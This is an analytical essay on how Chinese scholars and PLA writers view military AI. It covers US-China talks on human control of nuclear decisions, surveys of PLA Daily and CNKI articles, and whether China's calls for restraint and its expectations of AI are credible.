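China and the United States have officially agreed on one principle about military AI. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as Biden's former national security adviser Sullivan (2026) recalls in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. The agreement took a year of "grinding diplomacy", according to *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI*, by the Center for a New American Security (2026), a think tank in Washington. It rules out a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but it doesn't cover software that tracks launchers or systems that warn a president of an attack,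 so it leaves out most of the dangers that Chinese authors describe.

In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (May 2026), Sun Chenghao thinks mistrust and the difficulty of verification will limit talks on nuclear and military AI, and suggests the two sides first deepen the principles they already share. They could start by agreeing that people must use a second, independent source to confirm any AI warning of a nuclear attack. Neither side could inspect the other's command centre, but each would have good reason to comply because believing a false alarm would put its own country in danger.

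The two presidents agreed that same month to open a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the summit's three most important achievements. The talks had not begun by 3 September, when Tsinghua published a Chinese version of an article by Xiao Qian (2026), *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* ("China and the United States should jointly advance AI safety"). She urged both governments to move quickly and was mainly concerned about accidents with the most advanced AI models. The Center for American Progress (2026), in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, expected a first round that month and proposed that the two sides define urgent safety concerns and share research. It is unclear whether that round took place,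 or whether either government has agreed to put weapons on the agenda.

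## How foreign analysts read Zhu and the Chinese military debate

Few foreign analysts seem to have engaged with Zhu by name. Kania used the January 2017 *PLA Daily* article only for the advantages of AI in war. Her report therefore treats Zhu as evidence of ambition, though he may not have written the passages she relied on. His warning about misuse had already appeared in *China Daily* before her report, but readers who knew him only from the report would have missed that concern.

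The main text of *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (Kania 2020) mentions Zhu's university, NUDT, twice but not Zhu himself. Kania lists NUDT among the authoritative institutions whose scientists and strategists expect intelligent weapons to play an important and perhaps decisive part in future war. She also points to an NUDT laboratory that works on automatic target recognition.

The "Zhu" in Su and Yuan's endnotes is Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua, not Zhu Qichao. Zhu Qichao's frequent co-author Long Kun is cited on both sides of the argument. Long and Wen Lihao list what AI could do for nuclear forces. Long and Xu Nengwu want experts to agree in Track II talks before governments attempt a binding treaty, and they want export controls to keep AI-enabled small arms away from terrorists.

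Long also appears in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a 2024 study from Lancaster University. A footnote cites him as an example of the belief that AI will bring a third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear weapons. That footnote alone makes him seem enthusiastic about military AI, whereas his work with Xu makes him seem an advocate of arms control.

Su and Yuan describe Wen and Long as PLA analysts and add that the two were following an article by James Johnson in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. The quotation from Wen and Long in a collection of Chinese thinking therefore partly summarizes English-language research. It shows what Chinese specialists were reading, but it is poor evidence of what the PLA plans to do.

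### Do scholars' articles show PLA policy?

In 2017 Kania warned that the PLA's leaders might disagree about AI, and that technical officers probably saw it differently from commanders. She could find no formal strategy. Three years later the Central Military Commission had still not released one, so analysts had to rely on scholars' writing and newspapers.

Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, reviewed all of the about 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023 and found that 132 discussed the military use of AI. Forty dealt with command decisions, 27 with unmanned weapons, 14 with operations to influence what people think and feel, and ten with understanding the battlefield situation. Decision-making, the most common of these subjects, is also the centre of Zhu's 2025 case for AI.

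Because Takagi covered a whole year, he couldn't pick out only the alarming articles. The newspaper also belongs to the Central Military Commission, so its editors are unlikely to print what the leadership rejects. But they can print several views that the leadership tolerates, and Takagi often writes that "the PLA" believes something when his evidence is that a contributor argued it. He chose 2023 because Xi had stressed intelligentization the previous October. His sample may therefore show mainly how officers write once the leader has set the theme. (He is wrong, though, that the concept went unmentioned at the 2017 Party Congress.)

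The Lancaster study covers a much longer period. It examines all 140 articles from 1988 to 2022 in CNKI, China's largest academic database, that have both "intelligent" (智能) and "military" (军事) in their titles. Most are by people at military institutes, universities and companies. Ninety mention the United States, and the word for it appears more often than the names of all other countries combined. The writers overwhelmingly urge China to hurry. Li Hao and Du Yanbo are a rare exception, warning in 2022 that reforms based on a vague understanding of AI could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder".

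By this standard, Zhu's reliance on American examples is ordinary. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defense University, who co-wrote the most cited of the 140 articles, also drew inspiration from Deep Green.

The rule on title words excludes two of Zhu's own pieces, though. His 2017 *PLA Daily* article has "intelligent" in its title but not "military", and his review of Scharre's book has neither. The rule also excludes much of the Chinese writing about danger. Chen, Ge and Song's article on strategic stability lacks "military" in its title, as does Cai and Dai's, and Zhang and Du's article on autonomous weapons lacks both words. Some articles about danger do meet the rule, including Zhang Dongdong's. Caution is probably more common in Chinese scholarship as a whole than in these 140 articles, and the Lancaster study acknowledges that its sample leans toward believers in AI.

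Takagi found that PLA writers discuss the dangers of AI at length. This and the Lancaster finding can both be right, though they seem to conflict, because an author can list the dangers and still demand faster adoption, as Zhu did in 2025. He would count as aware of the risks under Takagi's approach and as another advocate of speed under the Lancaster approach.

The Lancaster study describes the articles it covers as offering insight into the military's official stance without representing it, and that seems about right for Zhu's articles too. His call for rapid adoption repeats a policy the leadership had announced years before, so it can't show that he influenced anyone. His "negative list" for core areas of national security would be a better test because it is more distinctive. A later PLA regulation containing such a list, or a record of him briefing the Central Military Commission on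 it, would be some reason to treat his articles as a guide to policy.

Purchasing records can show what the PLA as a whole wants. CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) points to a study of thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and CSET has also analysed 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts from the same two years. Yuan (2026) draws on the first study in *China and AI-Military Integration* to list decision support, target selection and the tracking of moving objects among the areas where the PLA is increasing its efforts. These areas fit Zhu's account of what AI is for.

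Procurement requests and contracts show what a unit wanted or agreed to buy, but not whether the system works or whether troops use it. They could also help test whether the PLA shares Zhu's reservations. If it does, some should include requirements for independent testing, a record of who approved each decision, and a way to stop the system.

### Are the calls for restraint sincere?

Su and Yuan judged in 2023 that China was unlikely to propose any rule restricting the development of military AI, because it was building AI into its forces at an accelerating pace. They noted that China hadn't defined the "responsible" development it called for. In their view, the belief that arms control might limit China's power still dominated Chinese thinking.

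Kania was harsher in 2020, when she connected Chinese diplomats' 2018 proposal for a narrowly defined ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons with "legal warfare" (法律战), in which a state uses law to constrain and discredit its rivals while avoiding constraints on itself. China repeated the narrow definition of these weapons in its 2022 working paper. In October 2019 a Chinese delegation at the UN called for a binding agreement on such weapons. A month later the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, said Chinese manufacturers were selling drones to the Middle East and advertising them as capable of full autonomy.

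China's more recent record is mixed. It endorsed the Hague call in 2023, but Yuan reports that it has declined to be bound by declarations from later summits in the series. Analysts he cites think it wants to keep as much flexibility as possible. The United States also stayed out of the February 2026 declaration. In October 2025, however, China's UN delegation urged countries to exercise restraint in developing AI weapons. That goes a little beyond what Su and Yuan expected because it concerns development, but the appeal was not binding.

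Chinese scholars suspect Washington of the same manoeuvre. Wang Meili and Du Chenjie, whom Su and Yuan quote, wrote in 2021 that the United States takes part in talks on autonomous weapons to gain time to build an absolute lead. Such suspicion is very hard to refute, because either side can dismiss almost any proposal as a delaying tactic.

The usual reply to the sceptics is that states often arm and negotiate at the same time, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. This is a good reply for rules on use, because China can keep building AI into its command posts and still benefit if both sides promise that people will make every decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi affirmed that principle a year after Su and Yuan published their forecast, but this did not refute the forecast because it placed no limits on development. Su and Yuan think that China wants both to prevent escalation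 and to keep its leverage.

There is some evidence that Zhu is sincere. He warned of the risks and argued that China needs speed in a single article in a Chinese journal, and he proposed supervision and ethical review for China's own systems. If he only wanted to slow the Americans down, he would do better to address his warnings to foreigners and not mention China's need for speed. He probably thinks the risks are real. His support for consultations and "buffer zones" doesn't show whether he would want China to accept a limit that put it at a disadvantage, because these measures would constrain China little.

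A government commitment that required China to give something up would be much better evidence. China could accept a definition of autonomous weapons that covers something its own companies sell, or stop exports of drones that sellers advertise as fully autonomous. It could also publish rules like the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons; Kania knew of no Chinese equivalent in 2020. If China instead kept proposing limits on American systems and rejecting any that touched its own, the sceptics would have the better case. One Chinese text in Su and Yuan's collection already criticises China's position on autonomous weapons as ambiguous and says this reduces China's influence.

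### Do Chinese writers overrate AI?

Takagi's survey doesn't support the suspicion among some American experts that Chinese theorists overlook the weaknesses of AI. Contributors to *PLA Daily* warned about unmanned weapons escaping control, unintended first strikes, and operations too fast for political leaders to follow. Some also understood why AI that works well on civilian data may not do so in war. Machine learning needs large amounts of labelled data, but reconnaissance data are unlabelled, and the enemy adds false data through camouflage and deception.

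Zhu's reservations are mainly about opaque algorithms, interacting systems and accountability, and they only partly overlap with these. He doesn't discuss unintended first strikes in his 2025 article, so the military's own newspaper was blunter about that danger than he was.

Some of Takagi's contributors recognise the dangers of military AI but may still expect too much of it. They foresee AI first advising commanders, then drafting entire operational plans, and finally dominating decisions in battle. As evidence that the last stage is coming, they say that AI has beaten 90 per cent of candidates in the American bar exam and 99 per cent in a biology olympiad, so it may well surpass most commanders. AI has improved enormously since 2023 and they may turn out to be right, but exam results are weak evidence because exam questions, unlike decisions in battle, have settled answers and involve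 no opponent trying to deceive the candidate.

The newspaper also compares the problems of conventional war to the horse manure that piled up in London's streets, which seemed an insoluble problem until cars replaced the horses. But one could say the same of any new technology, including those that disappointed. Takagi's counterexample is Giulio Douhet, an Italian strategist who argued in the 1920s that bombing could win wars by itself. In the Second World War, Takagi writes, no country surrendered because of bombing alone, and defenders developed radar and anti-aircraft guns. But he doesn't dismiss the Chinese bet. Germany began working out its theory of tank warfare while tanks were still primitive, and in 1940 it defeated a French army that had more and better tanks.

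Chinese writers may be most likely to make mistakes when they interpret American sources. Kania found that Chinese assessments tend to exaggerate American capabilities, and the Lancaster study shows how much of the debate focuses on the United States. A writer who mistakes a Pentagon programme's goals for its results will overrate both AI and the American lead. Zhu comes close to making this mistake when he discusses Deep Green. The PLA also has no recent combat experience to correct such mistakes, although Kania thought it fairly pragmatic about whether new technology is safe and reliable.

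Career incentives and politics could also raise expectations. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) report in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* that the PLA sees intelligentization as essential to its goals, including matching or exceeding American forces by mid-century. An officer has little to gain from writing that it doesn't work. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, from the National Bureau of Asian Research (NBR), an American institute, lists unreliable systems, untrustworthy data and a shortage of talent as obstacles to AI in command. It also suggests that if corruption among senior officers continues, the leadership might turn to AI to bypass disloyal commanders. Adoption could then go ahead even if the software were mediocre.

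Kania expected the Party's concern for control to have the opposite effect, because leaders who hesitate to trust individual officers may hesitate even more to trust machines. In 2017 she had thought the PLA might be less averse than the United States to removing people from decisions, but by 2020 she saw no clear evidence that it was keener to do so than other armed forces.

The most recent of these readings, by Yuan, is closer to her later view. He writes that Chinese analysts' trust in AI remains relatively low and that they insist on human intervention in nuclear command, even though they regard AI as indispensable to modernizing the PLA. He calls China's positions on military AI ambivalent. Yuan co-wrote the 2023 survey and repeats several of its conclusions almost word for word, so his paper is only modest evidence that Chinese opinion has stayed the same.

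The best evidence on whether Chinese writers overrate AI would come from exercises in which some staffs use AI and others don't, against an opponent who is free to jam and deceive them. Zhu's case for AI includes no such comparison. The PLA may have made one, but in 2020 Kania could find no public statement of how it tests such systems. Outsiders might learn something from whether units still practise fighting with the software switched off. If they do, their commanders probably trust AI less than the boldest contributors to *PLA Daily* do.
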